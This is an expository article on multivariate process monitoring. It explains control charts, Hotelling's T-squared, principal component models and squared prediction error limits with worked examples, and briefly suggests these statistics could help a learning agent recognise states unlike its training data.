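# Hotelling's T-squared and squared prediction error: process monitoring with correlated measurements, and its use for detecting novel states in agents

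## How single-variable control charts miss faults in correlated measurements

Hotelling's T-squared and the squared prediction error (SPE) are two statistics for detecting abnormal behaviour in a process with many correlated measurements. Engineers in chemical plants, refineries and factories usually compute both. Each reduces a sample (the readings of all the sensors at one moment) to a single number, and a high number is a sign that the process has changed. T-squared measures how far the sample lies from the average of normal operation, allowing for how the variables normally vary together. SPE measures how far the sample departs from the normal relationships between the variables. A newer possible use for the two statistics is to warn a learning agent that it has entered a situation unlike those in its training.

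Engineers adopted the two statistics because of a weakness in an older tool, the control chart, which follows one variable at a time.

### The control chart

Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs invented the control chart in the 1920s to separate two sources of variation, common causes and special causes. Common causes are the usual, unavoidable influences that make every process fluctuate a little, such as differences between deliveries of raw materials, changes in the weather and noise in the instruments. A special cause is a particular event that somebody could find and remove, such as a sticking valve or a contaminated feed. A process is under normal operating conditions when only common causes affect it.

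The chart plots the variable against time. According to NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, a page in the US standards institute's engineering statistics handbook, the centre line marks the mean under normal operating conditions. Two control limits, one above the centre line and one below, are set far enough out that almost every normal point falls between them. A point outside the limits is an alarm that prompts a search for a special cause.

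A control chart helps people find the cause of a disturbance but does not adjust the process. MacGregor and Kourti (1995), in *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes*, contrast it with automatic feedback control, which holds an important variable steady by adjusting less important ones. This moves the variation into those variables without removing the disturbance, so they recommend running charts on top of the feedback system.

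Control limits are usually set three standard deviations either side of the mean. If the variable follows a normal distribution, 0.27% of normal samples fall outside these limits by chance, which is the false alarm rate. NIST calls the customary rate of two in a thousand "purely arbitrary" and leaves the choice to managers, who must decide how many pointless searches they will tolerate. The rate also depends on the shape of the distribution. For a count that averages 0.8 per sample, NIST puts the chance of exceeding the upper limit at 0.9%, rather than the intended 0.1%. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) adds that the only guarantee for every distribution is that no more than about 11% of samples from a stable process will fall outside the limits.

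A second way to describe a chart is by its average run length, the mean number of samples until an alarm. This should be long under normal operating conditions, when every alarm is false, and short after a fault. With three-standard-deviation limits and independent samples, the normal average run length is 1/0.0027, or about 370. SigmaXL's *Shewhart ARL*, a page from a software vendor, lists an average run length of 2.0 samples after the mean shifts by three standard deviations, but 43.89 after it shifts by one. Tighter limits detect faults sooner but cause more false alarms. With limits at 2.58 standard deviations, which 1% of normal samples fall outside, the one-standard-deviation shift takes about 17 samples to detect on average, and a false alarm occurs about every 100 samples instead of every 370.

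Engineers set up a chart in two stages. In Phase I, they collect past data, look for special causes, remove the samples those causes affected, and estimate the mean and standard deviation from the remaining data, called the reference set. In Phase II, they fix the limits and compare each new sample with them.

In the first stage, engineers need a model of normal behaviour to recognise abnormal samples, but they cannot fit the model properly until they have removed those samples. *An Overview of Phase I Analysis for Process Improvement and Monitoring* (Jones-Farmer, Woodall and colleagues, 2014) describes this problem and quotes Shewhart's 1939 remark that "the most difficult job of all is to choose the sample" on which to base the limits. If faulty samples stay in, they inflate the standard deviation and widen the limits, so later faults of the same size go undetected. The reference set must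 also be large, because estimating variability takes much more data than estimating a mean.

### Two charts and one bad lot

Most products have several properties that matter, and the traditional practice is to keep a separate control chart for each. MacGregor and Kourti use an imaginary product with two quality variables to show how this can miss a fault. Under normal operating conditions the two variables have a correlation of -0.94, so when one is high the other is almost always low. Every point on both charts is within the 99% limits, yet a customer has complained about one lot. The same customer was content with all the other lots, many of which were much further from target on both variables. A plot of one variable against the other shows that the bad lot lies well away from the narrow band containing all the others.

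Suppose two variables have a correlation of -0.94, and each is measured in standard deviations from its mean, so that its 99% limits are at plus and minus 2.58. Lots at (2, 2) and (2, -2) are both within the limits on both charts. But when the first variable is 2, the correlation implies a second variable of about -1.88, with a standard deviation of only 0.34. The lot at (2, -2) is close to that value, while the lot at (2, 2) is more than eleven of those standard deviations away, which in practice would never happen under normal operating conditions.

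The covariance matrix describes how variables move together by listing the covariance of each pair. The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when they tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. The covariance of a variable with itself is its variance. Dividing a covariance by the two variables' standard deviations gives their correlation, so covariance and correlation are equal for variables measured in standard deviations. The covariance matrix in the example therefore has the rows (1, -0.94) and (-0.94, 1).

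An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. Multiplying the matrix above by (1, -1) gives (1.94, -1.94), which is the same vector 1.94 times as long. Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (0.06, 0.06). The eigenvectors are therefore the two diagonals of the plot, with eigenvalues of 1.94 for the falling diagonal and 0.06 for the rising one. Each eigenvalue of a covariance matrix is the variance of the data along its eigenvector, so normal lots have a standard deviation of 1.39 (the square root of 1.94) along the falling diagonal and 0.245 along the rising diagonal. The falling diagonal accounts for 97% of the total variance of 2.

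This explains why the two lots differ so much. Both are 2.83 units from the mean in ordinary distance, but that distance is 2.0 standard deviations for (2, -2), which lies along the falling diagonal, and 11.5 for (2, 2), which lies along the rising one. Hotelling's T-squared scales distance in each direction in this way.

The limits of two separate charts form a square on the plot, extending 2.58 standard deviations from the centre to each side. If the variables are jointly normal, the smallest region that holds 99% of normal lots is a tilted ellipse with its axes along the eigenvectors. It reaches 4.2 units from the centre along the falling diagonal and 0.74 along the rising one. More than 60% of the square's area lies outside this ellipse, and a lot anywhere in that area is abnormal but raises no alarm. The tips of the ellipse also extend beyond two corners of the square, so a lot at (2.8,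 -2.8) sets off both charts although it lies inside the ellipse.

A sample shows marginal novelty when a single variable is outside its usual range. It shows joint novelty when every variable is within its usual range but the combination has not been seen before. Separate charts can test only for marginal novelty, whatever their limits, because each chart leaves out the values of the other variables at the time.

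This matters more when the correlation is stronger. *Process analysis, monitoring and diagnosis, using multivariate projection methods* (Kourti and MacGregor, 1995), a companion tutorial, gives a similar example with a correlation of 0.8. The lot that breaks the pattern, (2, -2), lies 6.3 standard deviations out along the narrow direction. At a correlation of 0.5 it would lie 4.0 standard deviations out, still outside the 99% ellipse. With no correlation the distance would be 2.8, and the lot would fall inside the ellipse, which would be a circle of radius 3.03. The box is therefore a fair approximation for independent variables but a bad one for strongly correlated variables.

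The lot with the complaint is invented, but measured data can behave the same way. The textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* works through 20 groups of four measurements on two quality characteristics, with a correlation of about 0.92. Separate charts of the group averages give no alarm for either characteristic. A joint chart flags groups 10 and 20, whose pairs of values fall outside the ellipse even though neither value in either group is unusual on its own. The chapter does not report whether anyone found a physical cause for these two groups, so they are evidence that separate charts can miss unusual combinations of values in real data, but not that such combinations always mark a fault.

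Kourti and MacGregor monitored a simulated reactor that makes low-density polyethylene while fouling gradually built up in its first zone. They tracked five quantities: two measures of molecular weight, two of the branching of the polymer chains, and the share of raw material that the reactor converts. A T-squared chart on all five detected the effect in every faulty sample. Single-variable charts would have missed samples 52 and 53, in which each value was within its own limits but the combination did not match the usual correlations. The deviations were larger later in the fault. Because the reactor was simulated, the start of the fault is known exactly, but the setting is also cleaner than a working plant.

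### False alarms across many charts

Using separate charts also increases the chance of a false alarm, even when the variables are independent. If each of *p* independent charts has a false alarm rate *a*, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm on a given sample is 1 - (1 - *a*)^*p*.

| Number of independent charts | Samples with a false alarm, at 1% per chart | Samples with a false alarm, at 0.27% per chart |
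|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.27% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 12.6% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 55.6% |

With 50 charts, each with a 1% false alarm rate, the average run length under normal operating conditions is about two and a half samples. Operators who get false alarms that often will stop checking the alarms.

Widening the limits on every chart lowers the overall false alarm rate but makes each chart less sensitive to faults. To bring 50 independent charts back to 1% overall, each chart may have a false alarm rate of only 0.02%, which puts its limits at 3.72 standard deviations instead of 2.58. If a fault shifts one variable by three standard deviations, that variable's chart raises an alarm on 66% of samples with the original limits and 24% with the wider ones. The average wait for an alarm therefore rises from about one and a half samples to more than four.

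Widening the limits works even worse when the variables are correlated, because the formula above assumes independence. Fifty sensors that all measured the same thing would give a false alarm on 1% of samples, not 39.5%, because they would all exceed their limits together. Limits set for 50 independent charts would then be far too wide. Real plants fall somewhere between independence and perfect correlation, and finding out where requires the joint distribution, which separate charts ignore. *Multivariate Control Charts* also points out that separate charts on correlated variables already tend to miss real changes, and that widening the limits makes them even less sensitive. On the plot, the box grows while the ellipse stays the same. With limits at 3.72, even a lot at (3.5, 3.5) would pass.

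### Plants with hundreds of sensors

These defects were tolerable for a factory that measured a few properties of its finished product. But by the mid-1990s, according to MacGregor and Kourti, computers were connected to nearly every industrial process and recorded temperatures, pressures and flow rates every second, perhaps for hundreds of variables. Factories measured product quality much less often. Researchers had begun to analyse such records as a whole in the 1980s. MacGregor and Kourti list studies by Denney and colleagues on a sulphur recovery unit (1985) and by Moteki and Arai on a polyethylene process (1986), among others. In 1991 Slama analysed more than 300 variables from one section of a refinery.

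Sensors in a plant are correlated because, MacGregor and Kourti argue, only a few underlying events drive a process at any time, and the many measurements all reflect those events. If the feed gets hotter, dozens of temperatures, pressures and flows move in a pattern that the equipment and the chemistry determine. Such data resemble the narrow ellipse, but in hundreds of dimensions, with a few long directions and many short ones. Principal component models, which underlie the squared prediction error, separate the long directions from the short ones. Using all the variables together can also make monitoring more sensitive. An important event may move each variable by less than its usual noise, but if it moves many of them in a consistent pattern, a method that combines them can average out the noise.

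The wide use of single-variable charts is poor evidence that they are adequate. Kourti and MacGregor complained in 1995 that industry still used almost no other form of monitoring, even though these charts could mislead. Nearly thirty years later, Zwetsloot and colleagues still describe single-variable charts as the most used in practice. They blame the slow movement of knowledge from journals to factories and a lack of software for more advanced methods. They also note that automation keeps making the standard charts less useful, because it brings more frequent sampling and more cross-correlated data.

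### The same problem for an agent

In machine learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action. The state describes that situation at one moment, often as a list of numbers, much like a sample from a plant. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the reward function assigns each state a number for how desirable it is. Designers fit or check the reward function on the states that occur in training. Under distribution shift, the agent later meets states from a different distribution, where the reward may no longer reflect what the designers wanted. Suppose a delivery robot drove fast on empty roads and slowly among pedestrians during training. Driving fast among pedestrians is new to it, although the speed and the number of pedestrians are each within their usual ranges. As in process monitoring, the agent has to compare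 such a state with a reference set, here the training states, and recognise it as unfamiliar before relying on the reward.

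## Hotelling's T-squared: distance from the mean, scaled by the covariance

### From Student's t to bombsights

T-squared began as a test on averages, more than a decade before anyone used it for monitoring. Hotelling's *The Generalization of Student's Ratio* (1931) extended Student's t from one variable to several. As Hotelling recalled, a statistician writing as "Student" in 1908 examined the ratio of a sample's mean to its standard deviation. Student's t divides the gap between an observed average and a hypothetical mean by the standard error of that average, and a large value means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Hotelling replaced the single variable with a list of variables and the variance with a covariance matrix, and his T equals Student's t when the list has only one variable.

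The new test gives exact probabilities for normal data even though the true covariances are unknown, so users do not need to know whether the variables are correlated. Hotelling (1936) also pointed out that linear transformations leave the result unchanged. An engineer can switch a thermometer from Celsius to Fahrenheit, or replace two flow rates with their sum and difference, and get the same T-squared.

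The use of T-squared in quality control dates from the Second World War. *A Generalized T Test and Measure of Multivariate Dispersion* (Hotelling, 1951) describes his work on testing bombsights, which appeared in a confidential report in 1944 and a paper in 1947. *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts* (Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos, 2006) traces the field of multivariate process control to the 1947 paper.

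Each test bomb had two errors: a range error along the aircraft's line of flight and a deflection error across it. Inspectors had to decide which combinations of the two showed that a bomb, or the equipment or crew that dropped it, was defective. Deflection errors were distinctly larger than range errors, because a crew cannot easily correct the aircraft's course in the last few seconds. Normal bombs therefore fell in an elliptical pattern, which a circular boundary around the target would not fit.

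Hotelling argued that fewer defective bombs would pass as normal with an elliptical boundary than with a circular one, if both contained 99% of normal bombs. The ellipse needs less area to contain that share because it follows the places where normal bombs fall most densely. When a manufacturing defect scatters bombs widely, the chance that a defective bomb lands inside a boundary is roughly proportional to the area inside. He claimed this advantage for "a very extensive class of abnormal bombs (though not all kinds of abnormality)". If inspectors know how a particular defect moves the bombs, they may be able to draw a better boundary for it. T-squared is therefore a good general-purpose detector when people don't know what the next fault will look like.

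J. E. Jackson did much to bring the method into industry. According to a patent, *Process verification in photographic processes*, manufacturers had already used T-squared to monitor black-and-white film, an application Jackson described in his 1991 textbook on principal components. Bersimis and colleagues list four conditions that Jackson set for any multivariate procedure. The procedure must show whether the process is in control, have a specified overall false alarm rate, account for the relationships between variables, and help identify the problem after an alarm. T-squared meets the first three conditions but does not meet the fourth by itself, because a single number does not show which variable is responsible.

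### The formula and its decomposition

Let *x* be the list of *p* measurements in a sample, *m* the list of their means in the reference set, and *S* the covariance matrix of the reference set. Full T-squared, which uses every direction in the data, is

T² = (*x* - *m*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* - *m*)

The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so the product is a single number. *S*⁻¹ is the inverse of *S*, the matrix that undoes multiplication by *S*. With one variable, the formula reduces to the squared deviation divided by the variance, so T is the number of standard deviations from the mean.

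With several variables, T-squared is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, named after P. C. Mahalanobis, who used a multiple of it to compare the body measurements of castes in Bengal. Hotelling explained the distance by picturing normal samples as an elliptical cloud. Stretching and shrinking the cloud's axes can turn it into a sphere with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary distance from the centre after this change.

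The eigenvectors of *S* give an equivalent formula that is easier to interpret. They are at right angles to one another, and each can be given a length of 1. The score *t*ᵢ is the sample's coordinate along eigenvector *i*, measured from the mean. The deviation *x* - *m* is therefore the sum of the eigenvectors, each multiplied by its score. Because *S*⁻¹ undoes multiplication by *S*, it divides the length of each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, λᵢ. The final multiplication by *x* - *m* pairs every eigenvector with every other, but the product of two different eigenvectors is zero because they are at right angles. What remains is

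T² = *t*₁²/λ₁ + *t*₂²/λ₂ + ... + *t*ₚ²/λₚ

Because λᵢ is the variance along eigenvector *i*, each term is a squared number of standard deviations.

In the earlier example, the eigenvalues were 1.94 along the falling diagonal and 0.06 along the rising one. The lot at (2, 2) has a score of 0 on the falling diagonal and 2.83 on the rising one, so its T-squared is 8/0.06, or 133.3. The lot at (2, -2) has a score of 2.83 on the falling diagonal and 0 on the rising one, so its T-squared is 8/1.94, or 4.12.

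Adding the squared standardised deviations would give 8 for both lots. Karl Pearson had proposed a measure of this kind, the "coefficient of racial likeness", for comparing populations. He knew that it should allow for correlations, but Hotelling suspected that Pearson had left them out because inverting a covariance matrix by hand was so laborious.

### Control limits

Suppose engineers know the mean and covariance of normal operation exactly, and the measurements are jointly normal. Each score divided by its standard deviation is then an independent standard normal variable. T-squared is the sum of the squares of these *p* variables, so it follows a chi-square distribution with *p* degrees of freedom and a mean of *p*. For two variables, the chance of exceeding a value *c* is e^(-*c*/2), so a false alarm rate of 1% requires a limit of 9.21. The lot at (2, -2) passes with a T-squared of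 4.12, a value that about 13% of normal lots exceed. The lot at (2, 2) has a T-squared more than fourteen times the limit.

The chart needs only an upper limit, because a low T-squared means the sample is close to the mean. Each sample gets one test, so a 1% false alarm rate stays at 1% for any number of variables, whereas the overall rate would grow with a separate chart for each variable. At 1%, the average run length under normal operation is 100 samples if the samples are independent.

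Bersimis and colleagues explain that after a change in the mean, the average run length depends only on the Mahalanobis length of the change. In the two-variable example, if both means rise by one standard deviation, the change goes against the correlation, and the chart raises an alarm on almost every sample. If one mean rises by one standard deviation and the other falls by the same amount, the change follows the correlation, and the first alarm takes about 24 samples on average.

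In practice, engineers estimate the mean and covariance from a reference set of *n* samples. The errors in these estimates tend to make new samples look further from the mean than they are, so the limit has to be higher. MacGregor and Kourti give it as

[*p*(*n* - 1)(*n* + 1) / (*n*(*n* - *p*))] × F

where F is the 99th percentile, for a 1% false alarm rate, of the F distribution with *p* and *n* - *p* degrees of freedom. (The F distribution describes the ratio of two independent estimates of the same variance.) With 50 samples and two variables, the limit is about 10.6.

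A different limit applies to the samples in the reference set, which engineers check for special causes in Phase I. Each of these samples has pulled the estimated mean towards itself and widened the estimated covariance in its own direction, which lowers its T-squared. For these samples, T-squared is (*n* - 1)²/*n* times a beta variable with parameters *p*/2 and (*n* - *p* - 1)/2. Tracy, Young and Mason used this earlier result to derive the appropriate limit in 1992. A beta variable lies between 0 and 1, so with 50 samples in the fit, T-squared cannot exceed 48.02, however extreme a sample is.

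The following limits are for two variables and a false alarm rate of 1%. The last column gives the false alarm rate for new samples if engineers use the chi-square limit of 9.21 by mistake.

| Samples in the reference set | Limit for a new sample | Limit for a sample in the fit | False alarm rate with the chi-square limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.3 | 7.6 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 10.6 | 8.5 | 1.7% |
| 500 | 9.3 | 9.1 | 1.1% |

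The error grows with the number of variables. For ten variables and 50 reference samples, the correct limit for a new sample is 35.0. The chi-square limit is 23.2, and about 8% of normal samples would exceed it. Hotelling made the same mistake on his first bombing charts, some of which summed T-squared over several bombs. He used chi-square limits because nobody had yet derived the exact distribution. When he later derived it, he found that the limits had been appreciably wrong even with 256 degrees of freedom in the reference set.

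Using the limit for new samples in Phase I causes the opposite error. With two variables and 50 samples, only 0.3% of normal samples in the fit exceed the limit of 10.6, so a faulty sample is more likely to stay in the reference set. In a small reference set, this mistake can make an alarm impossible. SAS's *The SHEWHART Procedure*, a software manual, analyzes the data that Tracy, Young and Mason used: 14 samples from the start-up of a chemical process, with measurements of impurities, temperature and concentration. The upper limit for samples in the fit is 7.14, which 2.5% of normal samples exceed. Only sample 1 is above it, with a T-squared of 10.93, of which 10.11 comes from a single principal direction. The largest value that any of the 14 samples could have is 12.07, which is below the limit of about 17.6 for new samples at the same false alarm rate.

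Even the correct limit applies to one sample at a time. If engineers check 50 normal samples with a 1% false-alarm rate for each, the chance that at least one exceeds the limit is roughly 40%. Williams, Woodall and colleagues, in *On the Distribution of Hotelling's T2 Statistic*, therefore set the rate for each sample from the overall rate they want. For a 5% chance of any false alarm among 50 samples, the rate for each sample is about 0.1%. This is an approximation because the T-squared values all use the same estimated mean and covariance, so they are not independent.

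These limits also depend on the data being jointly normal. Choi and Jung (2025), in *Impact of Data Distribution and Bootstrap Setting on Anomaly Detection*, simulated ten variables with skewed or heavy-tailed distributions. They compared T-squared with an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats samples that are quickly separated from the rest as abnormal. They set both limits to give an average run length of 370 samples before a false alarm. For log-normal data, the isolation forest needed 1.5 samples on average to detect a shift and T-squared needed 3.1. But the two methods did not differ significantly in AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random abnormal sample above a random normal one. This suggests that T-squared ranked the samples about as well and was slower largely because of where its limit fell. Non-normal data can also make the theoretical limit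 too low in a plant, as the operators of one monitor described later found.

### Outliers in the reference set

Hotelling advised testers to remove any bombs known to be defective before estimating the covariance. A single sample can have a large effect on the estimate. In the chemical start-up data, sample 1 has an impurity reading of 14.92, while the other 13 readings lie between 16.71 and 17.60. Including sample 1 raises the standard deviation of impurities from 0.26 to 0.60.

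An inflated covariance hides later faults, as an inflated standard deviation does on a single-variable chart. Suppose the reference set for the two-variable example contains 49 lots whose mean and covariance are exactly those given above, plus the bad lot at (2, 2). Including the bad lot raises the variance along the rising diagonal from 0.06 to 0.22. The bad lot still has a T-squared of 35, so engineers would find it in Phase I. But if they left it in, a smaller fault at (0.8, 0.8) would have a T-squared of 5.3 instead of 21.3 and would raise no alarm.

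Several bad lots can keep one another from being detected, which is called masking. If five of the 50 lots are at (2, 2), the variance along the rising diagonal reaches 0.79, and each of the five has a T-squared of only 8.2. A Phase I check would pass them all, because the limit for samples used in the fit is 8.5. A new lot at (2, 2) would also have a T-squared of 8.2 and would pass the limit of 10.6. With the correct covariance, its T-squared would be 133.3.

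A lasting change in the process can be even harder to detect. Williams and colleagues cite research on reference sets in which the mean jumps to a new level near the middle of the record and stays there. With the ordinary covariance matrix, the chance of an alarm falls below the false alarm rate, and a larger jump makes an alarm less likely. Half the samples are at each level, so the estimated mean lies midway between them, and the covariance includes the jump as if it were normal variation. When the jump is very large, its direction contributes just under 1 to the T-squared of every sample, so no sample stands out.

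One remedy is to estimate the covariance from the differences between consecutive samples. The difference between two independent samples has twice the covariance of one sample, so the estimate is half the average outer product of each difference with itself. A single jump affects only one difference and hardly changes the result. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate performs poorly with isolated outliers, each of which affects two differences. For outliers, they point to Vargas (2003), who fitted the covariance to the smallest ellipsoid that encloses a large part of the data, so that samples far outside it have little influence. Engineers seldom know beforehand whether a record contains outliers, a jump or both, which is a good reason to try more than one estimate.

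### Many correlated sensors

Full T-squared works well for a few quality measurements, but MacGregor and Kourti argue against using it on many highly correlated ones. Decomposed by eigenvalue, T-squared is a sum of squared scores, each divided by its variance, so every direction counts equally regardless of how much of the variation in the data it explains. They consider the directions with the smallest eigenvalues to be generally random noise, and a slight deviation there can cause an alarm even though it barely affects the measurements.

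Suppose two thermometers on the same pipe have a correlation of 0.9999. The eigenvalues are 1.9999 for their shared movement and 0.0001 for the difference between them. If the temperature is average but the two readings differ by one twentieth of a standard deviation, T-squared is 12.5, well above the limit of 9.21. If the pipe's temperature has a standard deviation of 2 °C, that difference is 0.1 °C.

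With more sensors, the covariance matrix may have no inverse. This happens whenever one measurement is an exact combination of others, such as a total flow that equals the sum of two branches. It also happens whenever the reference set has no more samples than variables, so the 300 variables that Slama analysed at a refinery would need more than 300 samples. Having only a few more samples than variables makes the calculation possible but not useful. With 40 variables and 50 samples, the limit for a new sample at a 1% false alarm rate is about 830, compared with 64 if the covariance were known.

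Extra sensors dilute the effect of a fault even when the covariance is known exactly. Adding a variable never lowers a sample's T-squared, but it raises the limit. Suppose a fault adds 20 to the average T-squared. With two variables, the average rises from 2 to 22, more than twice the limit of 9.21. With 50 variables, if the other 48 are unaffected, it rises from 50 to 70, still below the limit of 76.2.

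MacGregor and Kourti therefore recommend computing T-squared from only the first few principal components, a version known as retained T-squared. They made this argument about measures of product quality, where a deviation that hardly alters the product may not matter. The argument is weaker for finding faults, because broken correlations also show up in the directions of low variance. In the two-variable example, the rising diagonal accounts for only 3% of the variance, yet it contributes all of the bad lot's T-squared of 133.3. The bad lot's score along the falling diagonal is zero, so a T-squared computed from that component alone would also be zero, the same as for a lot exactly at the mean.

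A small eigenvalue can mean that the process closely follows some relationship, such as the agreement between two thermometers. A gap of 0.1 °C between their readings may then be the first sign that one of them is failing. But an eigenvalue can also be small by chance, because the reference set has too few samples, and then dividing by it only magnifies errors in the estimate. MacGregor and Kourti monitor the directions with small eigenvalues separately, using the squared prediction error, which sums the squared deviations without dividing by the eigenvalues.

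## The principal subspace and the squared prediction error

Engineers split the directions into two groups so that they can monitor those with small eigenvalues separately. The principal subspace is spanned by the few directions that carry most of the variation in the reference set. The residual subspace contains all directions at right angles to it, in which normal data hardly vary. Engineers monitor the principal subspace with retained T-squared and the residual subspace with the squared prediction error (SPE), which many papers call Q.

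*Control Procedures for Residuals Associated with Principal Component Analysis* (Jackson and Mudholkar, 1979) derived an approximate limit for SPE, which made it practical for control charts. MacGregor and Kourti credit the main ideas for monitoring continuous processes this way to *Multivariate statistical monitoring of process operating performance* (Kresta, MacGregor and Marlin, 1991) and to work that Wise and others published the same year.

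### Building the model

Engineers first choose a reference set from periods of normal operation, and this can take several rounds. In *Multivariate SPC Charts for Monitoring Batch Processes*, Nomikos and MacGregor (1995) used records of 55 polymer batches from a DuPont reactor, where each batch takes about two hours. They treated each batch, with 10 measurements at each of 100 points in time, as one sample of 1,000 variables. Their first model, fitted to all 55 batches, showed that batches 49 to 55 were unlike the rest. When they refitted it without those seven, eight more unusual batches appeared. The most extreme batches had hidden these eight, as in the masking example above. They removed the eight as well, along with four batches whose product was unacceptable or close to it, and kept the remaining 36.

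Engineers next centre the data by subtracting each variable's mean. They usually also divide by its standard deviation, so that a temperature and a pressure have the same variance. The covariance matrix of the scaled variables is then the correlation matrix of the original variables. Engineers centre and scale new samples with the means and standard deviations of the reference set.

Principal component analysis then finds the eigenvectors of this matrix and ranks them by eigenvalue. The first is the direction in which the reference set varies most. The second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Engineers keep the first *A* directions, which define the principal subspace. *A* can be small when the sensors are highly correlated. Leger, Garland and colleagues found in *Comparison of Multivariate and Univariate Statistical Process Control and Monitoring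 Methods* that two components adequately represented a simple process with 11 measured variables, so they needed two charts instead of 11.

To check a new sample, let *z* be the list of its scaled measurements and *P* the matrix whose columns are the *A* kept eigenvectors. The calculation has three parts:

- The scores are *t* = *P*ᵀ*z*, one for each kept direction.
- The modelled part is *Pt*, the point in the principal subspace closest to the sample.
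- The residual is *e* = *z* - *Pt*, the part of the sample that the model cannot reproduce.

The two statistics are

T² = *t*₁²/λ₁ + ... + *t*_A²/λ_A

SPE = *e*ᵀ*e* = *e*₁² + *e*₂² + ... + *e*ₚ²

SPE is the squared length of the residual, which equals the sum of the squared scores along all the discarded directions. We can compute the residual without finding those directions by subtracting the observation's projection onto the principal subspace from the observation, which saves computation when there are hundreds of variables.

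In the two-variable example, engineers would keep the falling diagonal (eigenvalue 1.94) and discard the rising one (0.06). A lot at (2, -1) has a score of 2.12 along the falling diagonal, so its modelled part is (1.5, -1.5) and its residual is (0.5, 0.5). Its T-squared is 4.5/1.94, or 2.32, and its SPE is 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.5. The table compares it with three other lots, using limits that 1% of normal lots exceed on each chart.

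| Lot | Retained T-squared (limit 6.63) | SPE (limit 0.398) | Chart with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, -2) | 4.12 | 0 | Neither |
| (4, -4) | 16.5 | 0 | T-squared |
| (2, -1) | 2.32 | 0.5 | SPE |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 8 | SPE |

The lot at (4, -4) follows the usual relationship between the variables but lies much further along it than normal lots do. The lot at (2, 2) breaks the relationship, and only SPE detects it, so engineers need both charts. MacGregor and Kourti add that when SPE is high, the model is not valid for that sample. The scores then describe only the part of the sample that the model can reproduce.

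On the plot, the two limits form a tilted rectangle. It extends 3.59 units from the centre along the falling diagonal and 0.63 along the rising one, so it follows the shape of the data much better than the square formed by two single-variable charts.

### Control limits

In *A New Approach to Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, Yamanaka, Namba and colleagues calculate the limit for retained T-squared with the same formula as for full T-squared, replacing the number of variables with *A*. Keeping few directions greatly reduces how much a small reference set raises the limit. With 50 samples and three directions kept, the 1% limit is about 13.5, compared with 11.3 if the covariance were known. The limit for full T-squared on 40 variables was about 830.

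SPE needs a different limit because its terms have different variances. If the data are jointly normal, each squared residual score is its eigenvalue times an independent chi-square variable with one degree of freedom. The two-variable example has only one residual direction, so its limit is exactly 0.06 × 6.63, or 0.398. With several residual directions, SPE is a sum of chi-square variables with unequal weights, which has no simple distribution.

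Jackson and Mudholkar's approximation uses three totals. Let θ₁ be the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, θ₂ the sum of their squares and θ₃ the sum of their cubes. The mean of SPE is θ₁ and its variance is 2θ₂. Its distribution has a long right tail, but raising SPE to a suitable power makes it nearly normal. That power is

*h*₀ = 1 - 2θ₁θ₃/(3θ₂²)

The quantity (SPE/θ₁)^*h*₀ then has a mean of about 1 + θ₂*h*₀(*h*₀ - 1)/θ₁² and a standard deviation of about *h*₀√(2θ₂)/θ₁. To get the limit, engineers go *c* standard deviations above the mean, where *c* is 2.326 for a 1% false alarm rate, and then undo the power:

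SPE limit = θ₁ [1 + θ₂*h*₀(*h*₀ - 1)/θ₁² + *c* *h*₀√(2θ₂)/θ₁]^(1/*h*₀)

In the two-variable example, *h*₀ is 1/3, the mean is 0.778 and the standard deviation is 0.471. The sum in brackets is 1.874, its cube is 6.585, and multiplying by 0.06 gives a limit of 0.395. The exact value is 0.398, so the approximation is good even with a single residual direction, where SPE is most skewed. The formula uses only the eigenvalues, the number of directions kept and the confidence level. These are also the inputs to *Jmlimit*, a function in Eigenvector's commercial software.

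George Box had published a simpler approximation in 1954. It treats SPE as *g* times a chi-square variable with *h* degrees of freedom. Matching the mean and variance of SPE gives *g* = θ₂/θ₁ and *h* = θ₁²/θ₂. *h* need not be a whole number, and it is an effective number of residual directions. If the discarded eigenvalues are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, *h* is 2.6 rather than 3, because the first direction contributes more variance than the others. The 1% limit is then 0.81 by Box's method and 0.84 by Jackson and Mudholkar's.

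Nomikos and MacGregor used Box's approximation without calculating any eigenvalues. They took the mean *m* and variance *v* of the SPE values in the reference set, and set *g* = *v*/(2*m*) and *h* = 2*m*²/*v*. This was convenient because they needed a separate limit for each of the 100 points in a batch. With only 36 batches, they combined the values from five neighbouring points to steady each estimate. The effective number of directions was low when a few variables were changing rapidly, such as between the two stages of the reaction, and higher in stable periods when most variables contributed evenly. They warn that outliers or a small number of SPE values can distort the estimates of *g* and *h*.

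Mu and Venkatasubramanian (2003), in *PCA with Efficient Statistical Testing Method for Process Monitoring*, give an even simpler limit, which treats the discarded eigenvalues as equal to their average. For eigenvalues of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, this limit is 0.76, which is somewhat too low. They also counted false alarms on new data from normal operation. In a small simulated process, SPE exceeded its 95% limit on 43 of 1,000 samples and its 99% limit on 6, compared with an expected 50 and 10. They then monitored 16 sensors in the Tennessee Eastman simulation, a widely used computer model of a chemical plant. Over 720 samples (36 hours) of steady operation, SPE exceeded the two limits 54 and 10 times, compared with an expected 36 and about 7.

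All these formulas assume that the residuals are jointly normal. Engineers who doubt this can set the limit directly from the SPE values of samples from normal operation. With 500 samples, they could set a 1% limit at the fifth-highest value. This method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but the limit depends on a handful of extreme samples. Even if the 500 samples are independent, the actual false alarm rate could easily lie between 0.3% and 2%.

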